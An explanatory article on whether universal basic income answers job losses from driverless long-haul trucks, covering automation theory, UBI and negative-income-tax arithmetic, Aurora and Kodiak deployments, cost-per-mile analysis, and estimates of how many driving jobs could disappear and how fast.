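# Universal basic income as a response to job losses from driverless trucks and other automation of routine work

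## Technological unemployment and universal basic income: the argument and its terms

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no test of income and no requirement to work. Technological unemployment occurs when machines or software take over work faster than displaced people find other work. Proposals to pay everyone long predate current worries about automation. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed a lump sum for every citizen at adulthood, and in 1848 the Belgian socialist Joseph Charlier proposed a regular "territorial dividend". Today UBI and technological unemployment are usually discussed together. In a short history in the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?*, the political theorist Juliana Bidadanure attributes the American revival of UBI since about 2016 mainly to the fear that automation will push people out of work at unprecedented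 rates.

The standard example is long-haul trucking, which means moving freight between cities, mostly on highways. It employs many people and pays fairly well without requiring a university degree, and highways are easier for a machine to drive on than city streets.

### The argument in five steps

1. Machines take over an occupation.
2. The people who worked in it lose their income.
3. Other work does not replace that income soon enough.
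4. Existing benefits do not fill the gap.
5. So everyone should receive an income.

In *Supply Chains, Work Alternatives, and Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Golemon, Allhoff and Broy work through nearly all of this argument using trucking as their example. They accept the economist's usual reply that automation in one industry creates jobs in others. Cheaper freight lowers costs for every company that ships goods, so those companies can sell more and hire more. But they question who gets the new jobs. Truck driving is middle-skill work, which takes more training than a high-school diploma and less than a four-year degree, and the American labour market has been adding jobs above and below that level. A driver without a degree can rarely move up, and the lower-skill jobs pay less or face automation themselves, as at supermarket checkouts and fast-food counters.

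Golemon and colleagues doubt that retraining will solve the problem of job losses from automation. They cite the coding classes offered to coal miners in Appalachia, where even willing miners could not get a fast and reliable internet connection. Company retraining schemes would also miss many truckers, because an owner-operator (a self-employed driver who owns or leases the truck) has no employer to run one. They also observe that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines often left the workforce and lived on disability payments. Their argument about public benefits is the least supported part of their case, because they give no figures for unemployment insurance, and a reader cannot tell how large a gap a new payment would have to fill.

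The argument also needs a reason to pay everyone, since a government could simply pay the truckers. Golemon and colleagues justify a universal payment by predicting that clerks, cashiers, accountants and secretaries will lose their jobs too, until most essential work needs no people. A narrower reason is that the losses also reach staff at truck stops and diners, whom a scheme for drivers would not cover. Even so, the three philosophers do not insist on UBI. They list it alongside a shorter working week and a job guarantee, and they worry that cash alone would not replace the sense of purpose that many people get from a job.

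### Routine work

The usual account of which work machines can take over comes from the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), they called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Routine tasks can be manual, such as moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, or clerical, such as record-keeping and calculation. A task is nonroutine if people can do it but cannot state the rules well enough for anyone to program them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the underlying point in 1966 when he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was a driver's skill.

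Trucking is therefore an awkward standard example of routine work. In their 2003 paper, Autor and colleagues listed truck driving as a nonroutine manual task, alongside janitorial work, and saw only limited opportunities for computers to replace people there. Yet Golemon and colleagues note that the company TuSimple completed a driverless truck run on public roads in late 2021. Two remarks in the 2003 paper's footnotes partly explain this. One, taken from Herbert Simon, is that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility in the machine, and an interstate is much more controlled than a downtown street. The other is that pattern-recognition software was already under development, though it had played little part in computerisation up to then. Such software does not need a programmer to write down how to drive. Whether long-haul driving counts as routine work therefore depends on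 how controlled the road is and what software can do at the time.

Workers can also lose tasks without losing their jobs. Autor and colleagues found that computers changed what people did within occupations that kept the same name, and that these changes accounted for almost half of the effect they estimated on demand for college-educated workers. For example, a bookkeeper who stops adding columns and starts advising clients has lost routine work but kept the job.

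### Displaced workers

A displaced worker is a person who loses a job because the job disappears, not because of conduct or performance. The official US count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), similarly covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. These categories don't separate automation from other causes, so a closure that followed a robot purchase is counted the same way as one that followed a recession.

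Still, the survey gives a sense of how people fare after displacement of any kind. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. Of those aged 25 to 54, 72.9 percent had found work, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. Among people who had gone from one full-time job to another, only about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

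### Keynes and the word "temporary"

The classic statement of technological unemployment is John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes described unemployment that arises because the discovery of ways to economise on labour is "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". *Labor's Paradise Lost* (Project Syndicate, 2014) stresses that he distinguished this from unemployment caused by slumps. A worker who loses a job in a slump may get it back when orders recover, but if a machine has taken over the job, the machine will do the extra work.

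Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and thought it meant that, in the long run, mankind was solving its economic problem. He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high a century later.

Keynes was writing about mankind over a hundred years, so the phrase offered no comfort to a man of fifty who lost his job in 1930. Keynes also did not promise that displaced workers would find new jobs, though people often quote the phrase as if he had. He thought that people would need less work and should share out what remained, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. He did not explain how people who worked so little would get their share of the new wealth, and UBI is one way to provide it.

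"Temporary" can mean that displaced workers recover their earnings, that their region recovers its jobs, or that total employment in the economy recovers. These outcomes can differ widely, as the example of a hypothetical town shows.

Suppose a town called Carrow has 5,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are in long-haul trucking and pay $60,000 a year. Driverless trucks take over all 1,000. The diners, motels and repair shops that depended on the drivers then cut another 200 jobs. Freight becomes cheaper, and over the next ten years retailers and warehouses in a city 300 miles away add 1,500 jobs that would not otherwise exist. The country now has 300 more jobs than at the start, so the loss was temporary for the economy as a whole.

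Carrow has 3,800 jobs, and no new businesses are opening there. Of the 1,000 drivers, 200 moved to the city and earn $45,000. Another 500 stayed and earn $36,000 in local jobs that younger people would have taken if they had not left to work in the warehouses. The remaining 300 never worked again. Average earnings across all 1,000 have fallen from $60,000 to $27,000. The loss was permanent for both Carrow and the workers, but it does not show up in the national employment figures.

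The town and the drivers could have fared differently from each other. If a warehouse had opened in Carrow in the tenth year and hired people in their twenties, the town would have recovered but most of the drivers would not. If all the drivers had instead moved away early and done well, the town would not have recovered.

### UBI, guaranteed income and negative income tax

The most widely used definition of basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and advocates, which adopted the present wording at a congress in Seoul in 2016. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five characteristics. The payment is periodic rather than a one-off grant, made in cash rather than food or vouchers, and paid to individuals rather than households. Everyone receives it, and there is no means test or requirement to work or show willingness to work.

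Many schemes that journalists call basic income fail at least one of these tests. Most emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic failed at least one, according to BIEN's *How Basic Income Became Impossible to Ignore* (2026), because they were one-off, went to households, depended on income or were based on past earnings. A scheme in the Marshall Islands comes closer. Since November 2025, the government has paid eligible citizens individually, every quarter and without conditions.

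That payment is about $800 a year, and the definition allows it. Some participants in Seoul wanted the definition to require an adequate amount, so that governments could not pass off a token sum as basic income. Others feared that this would rule out small schemes that might grow. The congress left the amount out and expressed its hope for a decent level in a separate resolution. The amount is crucial to the automation argument. Golemon and colleagues have in mind enough to cover groceries, utilities and housing, and $800 a year would cover none of these for an unemployed American trucker.

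Guaranteed income is regular cash without work conditions for a selected group, usually people below some income threshold. (Usage varies: some writers apply the phrase to every scheme that puts a floor under incomes, UBI included.)

A negative income tax is a payment that is largest for people with no income and shrinks at a set rate as earnings rise. The economist Milton Friedman made it famous in the 1960s, and the US government later ran trials of it. The Niskanen Center's *Universal Basic Income Is Just a Negative Income Tax* describes it as an extension of the ordinary tax system below zero, so that people under a certain income receive money from the tax office instead of paying it.

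Friedman thought a negative income tax could have the same result as a payment to everyone, including millionaires. Santens, in *Negative Income Tax is Not Cheaper Than Universal Basic Income*, reproduces an answer that Friedman gave in 2000. If the state pays everyone 1,000 units and taxes all earnings at 20 percent, people end up with the same money as under a negative income tax with a threshold of 5,000 units and a rate of 20 percent on either side of it. The economist Greg Mankiw has made the same point in dollars, in an example that the Tax Foundation sets out. A flat tax of 20 percent on all income pays for a UBI of $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. Under the alternative, a person with income below $60,000 receives 20 percent of the shortfall, and a person with income above $60,000 pays 20 percent of the excess. The results for four single-person households are as follows.

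| Earnings | UBI | Flat tax | Final income with UBI | Negative income tax: payment or tax | Final income with negative income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | receives $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $36,000 | $12,000 | $7,200 | $40,800 | receives $4,800 | $40,800 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 | neither | $60,000 |
| $90,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $84,000 | pays $6,000 | $84,000 |

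Under UBI, a person who earns *y*, pays tax at rate *t* and receives a basic income *B* ends up with *B* + (1 − *t*)*y*. Under a negative income tax with the same tax rate and a threshold *E*, the person ends up with *y* + *t*(*E* − *y*), which is *tE* + (1 − *t*)*y*. The two amounts are equal whenever *B* = *tE*, as they are here, since 20 percent of $60,000 is $12,000.

The two schemes differ in gross cost. The UBI pays these four households $48,000, and the negative income tax pays them $16,800. After the taxes in the table, both schemes cost the government $10,800 net. A critic who quotes the gross cost of a UBI and an advocate who quotes the net cost can be describing the same policy.

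The table also shows roughly what such a scheme would do for a displaced driver. A Carrow driver earning $60,000 gains nothing from it, since the tax cancels the payment. If the driver's wage falls to $36,000, final income is $40,800, so the scheme replaces $4,800 of the $24,000 in lost wages. A driver who never works again has an income of $12,000 a year.

A negative income tax and a UBI can give people the same amount on paper but may feel and work differently. Santens, who campaigns for UBI, notes that a negative income tax has to track people's incomes, and that last year's tax return may be badly out of date. This is a serious defect for a trucker who has just lost a well-paid job, because the return still shows the old income. A UBI would keep arriving regardless. Santens also cites an experiment at the University of Essex in which people did a paid task and owed tax on it. Those who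 had to pay the tax out of a benefit they had received in advance were about three times as likely to quit early as those who paid it out of their earnings. This is only one experiment, and Santens says the question needs more research.

### The two main positions

People disagree about UBI as a response to automation largely because they disagree about how long the fall in demand for human work will last. Forecasts about artificial intelligence are split in the same way. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found that even among experts who expect AI to replace workers without overturning civilisation, some foresee only partial automation of human labour and others foresee its near-complete replacement.

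Some argue that displacement is temporary because new kinds of work for people keep appearing, so those it hurts need only temporary help. Others argue that demand for human labour will fall permanently, so people will need permanent income support.

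## Driverless trucks now in service

The job losses that both camps argue about have barely begun in trucking. The two leading American companies are Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, and Kodiak AI, based in Mountain View, California. Aurora hauls freight without a human driver on highways in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Kodiak runs trucks with nobody aboard in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, and in early December 2026 it was still preparing its first highway service with an empty cab. Both companies' losses far exceed their revenue, and both have promised fleets many times larger within a few years.

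### What happens on a run

A driverless truck usually covers only the middle of a journey. A local driver collects a loaded trailer from a warehouse and takes it to a terminal beside the highway. Staff there inspect the driverless truck, fuel it, clean its sensors and attach the trailer. The truck then drives a fixed route to another terminal, where a second local driver takes the trailer to the customer. Some customers have warehouses close enough to the highway that they don't need the local drivers.

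A driverless truck's cameras detect signs and lane markings, its radar measures the distance and speed of other vehicles, and its lidar uses laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Software combines these readings, compares them with a stored map, predicts what nearby vehicles will do and sets the steering, throttle and brakes. The sensors need a long range because a loaded truck travelling at 65 miles an hour takes roughly 500 feet to stop. The truck also needs backup brakes and steering because there is no driver to take over if a part fails.

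Aurora still monitors its trips remotely, TribLive reports. Remote staff generally advise the software but don't drive the truck. For example, they might confirm that a lane is closed and approve a way round it. If the software cannot continue safely, it has to stop the truck by itself, ideally on the shoulder.

That last requirement separates Level 4 automation from the levels below it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while a person supervises. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system does all the driving and reaches a safe stop without help, but only under stated conditions, such as certain highways in certain weather. Level 5 would work anywhere a person can drive. Level 4 therefore relies on the kind of controlled environment Herbert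 Simon had in mind.

Companies expand those conditions gradually. Aurora began with one route between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 and by early 2026 had added nine more routes, night driving and driving in fog, according to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*. But Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) shows that the company was still testing how its trucks get through weigh stations, something human drivers do every day.

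### Trucks, miles and orders

Some trucks counted as driverless still have a person in the cab. Soon after Aurora's launch, the truck maker Paccar asked it to keep someone in the driver's seat, and FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* describes the same arrangement on the 600-mile run from Fort Worth. The observer doesn't drive, so the miles count as driverless, but a carrier that pays someone to sit in the cab saves nothing on labour. Aurora's second-generation trucks, built by International, are meant to run without an observer, but they began hauling freight only in July 2026.

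The table separates what the companies had done from what they were aiming for. Most of Kodiak's figures come from Wallace's *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). For Aurora, the mileage comes from Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), the early truck count from TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025), and the production rate from FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The revenue figures and the end-2026 fleet target come from *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

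| | Achieved | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora: trucks | 5 in October 2025; second-generation trucks in service from July 2026 | 200 by the end of 2026; production at a rate of 1,000 a year by then |
| Aurora: driverless miles | 440,000 by June 2026, many with an observer aboard | More than 250,000 a year for each truck |
| Aurora: revenue | $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 | About $80 million a year, at the pace reached by the end of 2026 |
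| Kodiak: trucks with nobody aboard | 37 by the end of September 2026, all in the Permian Basin | 200 by the end of 2027; 5,000 by the end of 2029 |
| Kodiak: highway service with an empty cab | None by early December 2026 | Five trucks between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026 |
| Kodiak: revenue | $3 million in the third quarter of 2026 | Over $1 billion a year, at the pace reached by the end of 2029 |

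Aurora's trucks covered 440,000 miles in some fourteen months, about what four long-haul drivers would have done at a typical 100,000 miles a year each. The pace was not rising before the new trucks arrived. The company passed 100,000 miles in October 2025 and 250,000 by January 2026, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). That is roughly 50,000 miles a month, compared with an average of about 40,000 from January to June. Reaching 200 trucks by the end of December would therefore depend almost entirely on vehicles that entered service in the second half of the year.

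The trucks have also driven too few miles to show whether they are safe. Aurora reports no incidents in its first 250,000 miles. But large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash only about once every 60 million miles, so Aurora's record is little evidence of how often its trucks would be in one.

Kodiak runs trucks with nobody in the cab, but they do not do long-haul work. They carry loads for Atlas Energy Solutions at low speed, and had completed about 58,000 paid hours by the end of September, according to 中财网's report on Kodiak's safety assessment, *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). Kodiak also hauls highway freight for carriers such as J.B. Hunt and Werner, with a safety driver at the wheel. Its first highway service without a safety driver is to cover 219 miles of a route from an IKEA distribution centre near Houston to a store near Dallas. In November the company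 put its "Autonomy Readiness Measure" at 99 percent, up from 91 percent at its previous earnings call. This is Kodiak's own measure of progress towards launch, so 99 percent means that little preparatory work was left. It does not directly measure the risk of a crash.

Orders vary in how firm they are. Hirschbach Motor Lines plans to put 500 Aurora trucks on the road in 2027 and 2028, but it has signed only a memorandum of understanding. Kodiak has a smaller but binding agreement to equip 75 trucks for DTL Transport, which Kodiak believes is the first publicly announced contract of its kind for long-haul driving. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn.

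### The cost of a mile

Aurora now mostly sells a complete service, in which it operates the truck, carries the insurance and aims to charge more than $2 a mile. From 2027 it wants to move customers to a subscription, under which the carrier would buy and manage the truck and pay Aurora only for the driving system and related services. Aurora aims to charge more than $0.85 a mile for this. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* compares that price with about $1.00 a mile for a human driver.

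The direct saving is therefore at most 15 cents a mile, or $90 on the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. Local driving at each end could easily cancel that saving. If the terminals add three hours of local work at $35 an hour, or $105 a trip, the carrier loses $15 on each run to El Paso and would gain only if the terminals were more than 700 miles apart.

Most of the commercial case for driverless trucks is that they don't have to stop for a driver to rest. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a lone driver covers 660 miles before the 10-hour rest and arrives a little over 27 hours after setting out, counting a required half-hour break. A driverless truck could arrive in under 17 hours, plus any fuel stops. Two drivers taking turns can match that, but the carrier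 has to find and pay both.

A truck that keeps moving also spreads its fixed costs over more miles. If loan payments and insurance come to $40,000 a year, they cost 40 cents a mile on a truck that covers 100,000 miles and 20 cents on one that covers 200,000. The busier truck needs replacing sooner, so the true gain is smaller. Suppose it is 10 cents a mile.

These pieces fit into one condition. Let *w* be the cost of a driver per mile, *s* the subscription, *u* the value per mile of the extra running, and *T* the cost of local driving per trip. On a run of *d* miles, the carrier gains if

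*d* × (*w* − *s* + *u*) > *T*.

With the figures above, a run has to be longer than 105 ÷ 0.25, or 420 miles, to save money. Fort Worth to El Paso is now long enough, but Kodiak's planned 219-mile IKEA route would not be unless the local driving cost much less. The result is very sensitive to the subscription price. At $0.95 a mile instead of $0.85, the break-even distance goes back up to 700 miles.

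The calculation leaves out any extra the carrier pays for a self-driving truck. It also assumes that the truck stays busy, which requires steady freight in both directions, few breakdowns and software that can handle the local weather. To reach Aurora's target of 250,000 miles a year, a truck would have to drive more than 11 hours every day at 60 miles an hour. At that rate, one truck would cover the whole fleet's 440,000 miles up to June 2026 in less than two years.

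A carrier must also believe that its supplier will stay in business. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 but still held nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. Kodiak ended September with $114 million and expected to use $42 million to $44 million over the next three months. At that rate, it would run out of money by mid-2027 unless it raised more.

Some carriers may use driverless trucks even if the saving is small, because they struggle to hire drivers. Paxton notes that the hours and the cost of qualifying put people off the job despite good wages. A driverless truck that fills a vacancy does not directly displace anyone, but it removes an opening that a driver might have taken.

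### Why the earlier forecasts failed

Paxton calls the sector in the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". Starsky Robotics sent a truck down a Florida highway with nobody aboard in 2019 and closed the following year. Embark Trucks wound down in 2023. Waymo shelved its trucking programme the same year to concentrate on driverless taxis. TuSimple, whose 2021 run Golemon and colleagues used as evidence that automation was close, announced it was withdrawing from the United States at the end of 2023. Aurora survived but missed its earlier target of launching in 2023.

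The forecasters went wrong mostly by assuming that a company that could demonstrate a driverless truck was close to running a daily service. A company can choose the day, road and weather for a demonstration, and can try again if it goes badly. A daily service also has to cope with burst tyres, debris, police directing traffic and roadworks missing from the map. Each of these problems is rare, but there are many of them, and finding and testing for them takes years in which a company earns almost nothing. Several firms ran out of money or gave up before they finished. Truck makers also had to design vehicles with backup brakes and steering, which a start-up could not do alone.

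Aurora is past the demonstration stage, since it carries freight for customers every week. The financial risk remains, and Kodiak is targeting 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029, but the industry has missed similar forecasts before.

### The rules that set the pace

Federal law does not clearly require a person in the cab, so states largely decide where driverless trucks may run. Texas and Arizona have welcomed them, which is one reason the routes are there. California barred tests of heavy autonomous vehicles on its public roads until 2026, when it began to issue permits. Kodiak received one in August, but Kodiak AI (2026) describes it as a "drivered" permit, which requires a person at the wheel. Kodiak's freight runs between Fresno and Los Angeles therefore replace no drivers yet. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, have challenged the permits in court.

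An older federal rule requires the driver of a truck stopped on or beside a highway to set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. In 2024 the federal trucking regulator refused to let companies use flashing lights on the cab instead, but in October 2025 it gave Aurora a temporary exemption.

The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill in Congress, would let Level 4 trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard and would override state laws that forbid them. For example, Interstate 10 runs from Texas through Phoenix to Los Angeles, next to the country's busiest container ports. If California keeps its requirement for a person at the wheel, a company sending a driverless truck west must hand the trailer over to a human driver before the state line, so the last stretch remains a driver's job. The bill would let the company run the whole route without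 one.

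## How many driving jobs automation would remove, and how fast

Estimates of how many American driving jobs automation could remove range from about 300,000 to more than 4 million. They differ mostly because researchers counted different groups of drivers, and fairly little because they disagreed about the technology. How many people would actually lose a job depends heavily on how fast automation happens, because drivers retire and change occupation every year anyway.

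### Where "3.5 million truckers" comes from

The figure of 3.5 million includes jobs that driverless highway trucks do not threaten, such as delivering pizzas. It matches a federal category called "driver/sales workers and truck drivers", which had 3,454,520 employees in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). That category includes 983,300 light-truck drivers, many of whom deliver parcels, and 409,180 driver/sales workers, who deliver goods such as restaurant meals or bread locally. Median pay is $21.57 an hour for the light-truck drivers and $18.64 for the driver/sales workers.

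That leaves 2,062,040 drivers of heavy trucks and tractor-trailers. Their median pay is $28.19 an hour, or about $58,600 a year for full-time work. Many of them are not long-haul drivers either, since the category includes people who drive cement trucks and moving vans. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation* shows that fewer than half work for trucking companies, which also do local work.

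| Group | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 3,454,520 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 2,062,040 |
| Heavy-truck drivers at trucking companies | 900,880 |
| Long-haul drivers | about 400,000 |

The last figure comes from Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025). Torc develops driverless trucks and has a commercial reason to prefer a small number, but an independent estimate discussed below is even smaller.

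The first three rows leave out the self-employed, and so do the pay figures, which therefore miss many owner-operators.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of heavy-truck drivers, including the self-employed, will rise 4 percent, from 2,235,100 in 2024 to 2,324,400 in 2034. This is weak evidence that driverless trucks will do little harm. The bureau's latest *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so its projections can show one occupation shrinking while others grow, but they cannot show mass technological unemployment.

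### From 294,000 jobs to 4.1 million

*Stick Shift* (Center for Global Policy Solutions, 2017) estimates that a rapid switch to vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere would eliminate 4.1 million jobs. That is every driving job in census data from 2010 to 2014, covering more than 3.1 million delivery and heavy-truck drivers, almost 600,000 bus drivers and almost 340,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs. Driverless trucks now in service can drive only on certain highways, so the figure is better read as an upper limit for those occupations than as a forecast.

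The Center's work is more useful for identifying who would struggle to replace lost driving income. About 93 percent of drivers had no bachelor's degree. In North Dakota, the median driving job paid $4,363 a year more than the median non-driving job, and for Hispanic workers nationally the difference was more than $5,800. The Center also reports that only about a quarter of jobless Americans received unemployment insurance in 2015, a figure that Golemon and colleagues left out of their case for a new payment. It proposes a "progressive basic income", paid through Social Security and scaled to a household's income or wealth. BIEN would not call that a basic income because it is means-tested.

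Viscelli (2018), a sociologist, reached a much lower figure in *Driverless?* by counting only the kind of job that developers wanted to automate. He assumed that trucks would drive themselves on highways while people drove on local streets, which put 294,000 long-distance jobs at risk. According to Fleet Maintenance's *Study projects autonomous trucks could replace nearly 300,000 long-haul drivers*, about 83,000 of these jobs paid $60,000 to $70,000 a year, mostly with parcel companies and with carriers that combine several customers' goods in one trailer. The other 211,000 involved hauling full loads for a single customer and paid $46,000 to $53,000, often under exploitative conditions. Fewer than a third of the jobs at risk therefore fit the usual picture of long-haul trucking as good middle-skill work.

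Trade publications often attach a timeline to Viscelli's estimate of 294,000 jobs, but they disagree on its length. Fleet Maintenance gives 25 years, while the AASHTO Journal, published by the association of state highway officials, gives a decade. Overdrive's *Autonomous trucks to steal some driving jobs, create others* reports that Viscelli offered no timeline. The estimate is most safely read as the number of jobs the technology could replace, whenever it arrives.

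Viscelli also expected new local driving and delivery jobs, possibly more than the number lost, though at lower pay. In *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022), Mohan and Vaishnav estimated instead that the extra local driving would not make up for the hours lost on the highway. They used federal data on freight shipments to estimate how many hours of driving machines could take over if people still drove at each end of the trip. Machines could take over up to 94 percent of long-haul hours if the trucks worked in all weather, but about 10 percent if they were confined to the sunny southern states.

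A simple calculation supports Mohan and Vaishnav, at least on long routes. Driving the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso takes about ten hours. If each driverless trip creates three hours of local driving, as in the earlier cost example, freight on the route would have to more than triple to replace the lost hours. Cheaper freight may well create delivery work elsewhere, but it would take a great deal of that work to offset the loss.

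Groshen, Helper, MacDuffie and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, simulated how the spread of driverless vehicles of all kinds would affect the whole economy. They estimated that 1.3 million to 2.3 million workers would lose their jobs over about 30 years. In the simulation, the increase in the national unemployment rate peaked in the late 2040s at 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points, or 100,000 to 220,000 extra people out of work at one time in a labour force of roughly 170 million. The increase is small because the losses are spread over decades and most displaced workers find other jobs before the next group loses theirs.

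The US Department of Transportation's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (2021) uses a model in which cheaper freight lowers prices, so people buy more and companies hire more. In the model, total employment was higher with automation by an average of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year over 30 years. Drivers were laid off only when adoption was fast. When it was slower, enough drivers left the occupation anyway that layoffs weren't needed.

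Both results are for the whole economy. The national unemployment rate can stay almost the same even when most of the drivers in a town like Carrow never earn as much again.

### Three reasons to expect smaller losses

Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, argue that predictions of millions of lost trucking jobs are overstated, partly because people misread the Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories. Both worked at the bureau (Land Line, *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*). They also argue that drivers do more than drive, and that technical requirements and complicated rules will hold driverless trucks back. Some of these arguments have held up better than others now that some trucks run without drivers.

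Earlier estimates that driverless trucks threatened only a minority of trucking jobs were right and still hold. Aurora's trucks do the highway part of long-haul work, which accounts for a minority of trucking jobs. But the number of long-haul jobs is not a firm upper limit on losses. The people who would otherwise drive Kodiak's trucks in the Permian Basin, for example, may not be long-haul drivers. Other work on fixed private routes could also be automated.

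Long-haul drivers do more than drive. They also inspect the truck, fuel it, check the load and deal with the customer. People still do these tasks on a driverless run, but the work goes to terminal staff and local drivers, so it is a much weaker reason to expect long-haul drivers to keep their jobs than to expect some work to remain. A long-haul driver could move into one of those other jobs and would probably be good at it, but there may not be one for every driver, and it may pay less.

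Technology and regulation have slowed the automation of driving more than they have ruled it out. Aurora's service on ten routes shows that software can do the highway driving in ordinary commercial use. Very few drivers have been replaced so far because many of Aurora's cabs still carry observers, the work on weigh stations is unfinished, and California requires a person at the wheel. In a book extract published as Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, MIT researchers found no support for fears that driving jobs would disappear rapidly. That finding has held up, though mostly because building and approving a fleet is slow.

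### Five years or twenty-five

Suppose that driverless trucks take over all 400,000 long-haul jobs at an even pace. Let *J* be the number of jobs, *N* the length of the rollout in years, *D* the number of drivers at the start of a given year, and *q* the share of drivers who leave the occupation each year anyway. The number who lose their jobs in that year is

*J*/*N* − *qD*,

or zero if the result is negative.

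The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 4.4 percent of heavy-truck drivers to leave the labour force each year, through retirement or for other reasons, and 5.6 percent to move to another occupation. The sum of these rates, *q*, is 10 percent.

In a five-year rollout, 80,000 jobs disappear in the first year. About 40,000 drivers leave anyway, so another 40,000 lose their jobs. Layoffs then rise each year, because a smaller workforce has fewer retirements. By the fifth year only 80,000 drivers remain, of whom 8,000 leave anyway and 72,000 lose their jobs. Over the five years, 280,000 drivers lose their jobs.

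In a 25-year rollout, 16,000 jobs disappear each year. Since 40,000 drivers leave in the first year, carriers would have to hire 24,000 new ones even as they bought driverless trucks. Enough drivers leave each year to cover the lost jobs until the sixteenth year. After that, too few drivers remain for 16,000 to leave each year, and 72,000 people lose their jobs in the last nine years.

Counting everybody who changes occupation may be too generous, because some of them were pushed out and because moving would become harder if automation also shrank the jobs that truckers usually move to. The second row of results below therefore counts only people who leave the labour force.

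| | Five-year rollout | 25-year rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs removed each year | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Drivers who lose jobs, if 10 percent leave anyway each year | 280,000 | 72,000 |
| Drivers who lose jobs, if 4.4 percent leave anyway each year | 347,000 | 174,000 |

On either assumption, the slower rollout displaces far fewer people, although it eventually eliminates the same 400,000 jobs. The rest of the loss falls on people who would have become truck drivers and now do something else. Some of them will earn less than they would have as drivers, but no count of displaced workers will include them. A UBI would reach them, while a scheme limited to displaced workers would not.

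A universal payment would replace only part of the lost income of drivers who do lose their jobs. The $12,000 a year in Mankiw's example is about a fifth of a heavy-truck driver's median pay.

Growth in freight would offset some of the job losses. Torc cites a forecast that American trucks will carry 13.99 billion tons in 2035, up from 11.27 billion in 2024, or about 2 percent growth a year. If people drove all the extra loads, that would create about 8,000 long-haul jobs in the first year, half the number that a 25-year rollout would remove each year. Torc, which is trying to sell driverless trucks, concludes that automation will add to the workforce rather than replace it. But driverless trucks could also carry the new freight.

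The number of driverless trucks needed gives some idea of which speed is realistic. 400,000 drivers, each covering a typical 100,000 miles a year, drive 40 billion miles in total. A fleet of 160,000 driverless trucks could do the same work if each covered 250,000 miles a year, which is Aurora's target. Building that fleet would require adding 6,400 trucks a year over 25 years, or 32,000 a year over five, plus replacements for any that wear out. Aurora was aiming for a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Kodiak's target is 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029, which at the same mileage would do the work of 12,500 drivers, or about 3 percent of the total.

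A five-year rollout starting now therefore looks very unlikely, but one starting in the 2030s is easier to imagine. Americans buy more than 200,000 new heavy trucks in a typical year, so factories could build 32,000 driverless ones if the software worked, the rules allowed them and they saved money. Drivers would also experience a five-year rollout if very little changed for 15 years and nearly all the jobs then disappeared in five.

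### Turnover, age and the driver shortage

Most of the high turnover at trucking companies is drivers moving between employers, so it doesn't mean automation could proceed quickly without layoffs. If 90 drivers leave a carrier with 100 trucks and all of them join its competitors, the carrier has a turnover rate of 90 percent, but the total number of truck drivers has not changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves such moves out of its estimates of job openings, which is why the attrition example uses 10 percent a year rather than a much larger figure.

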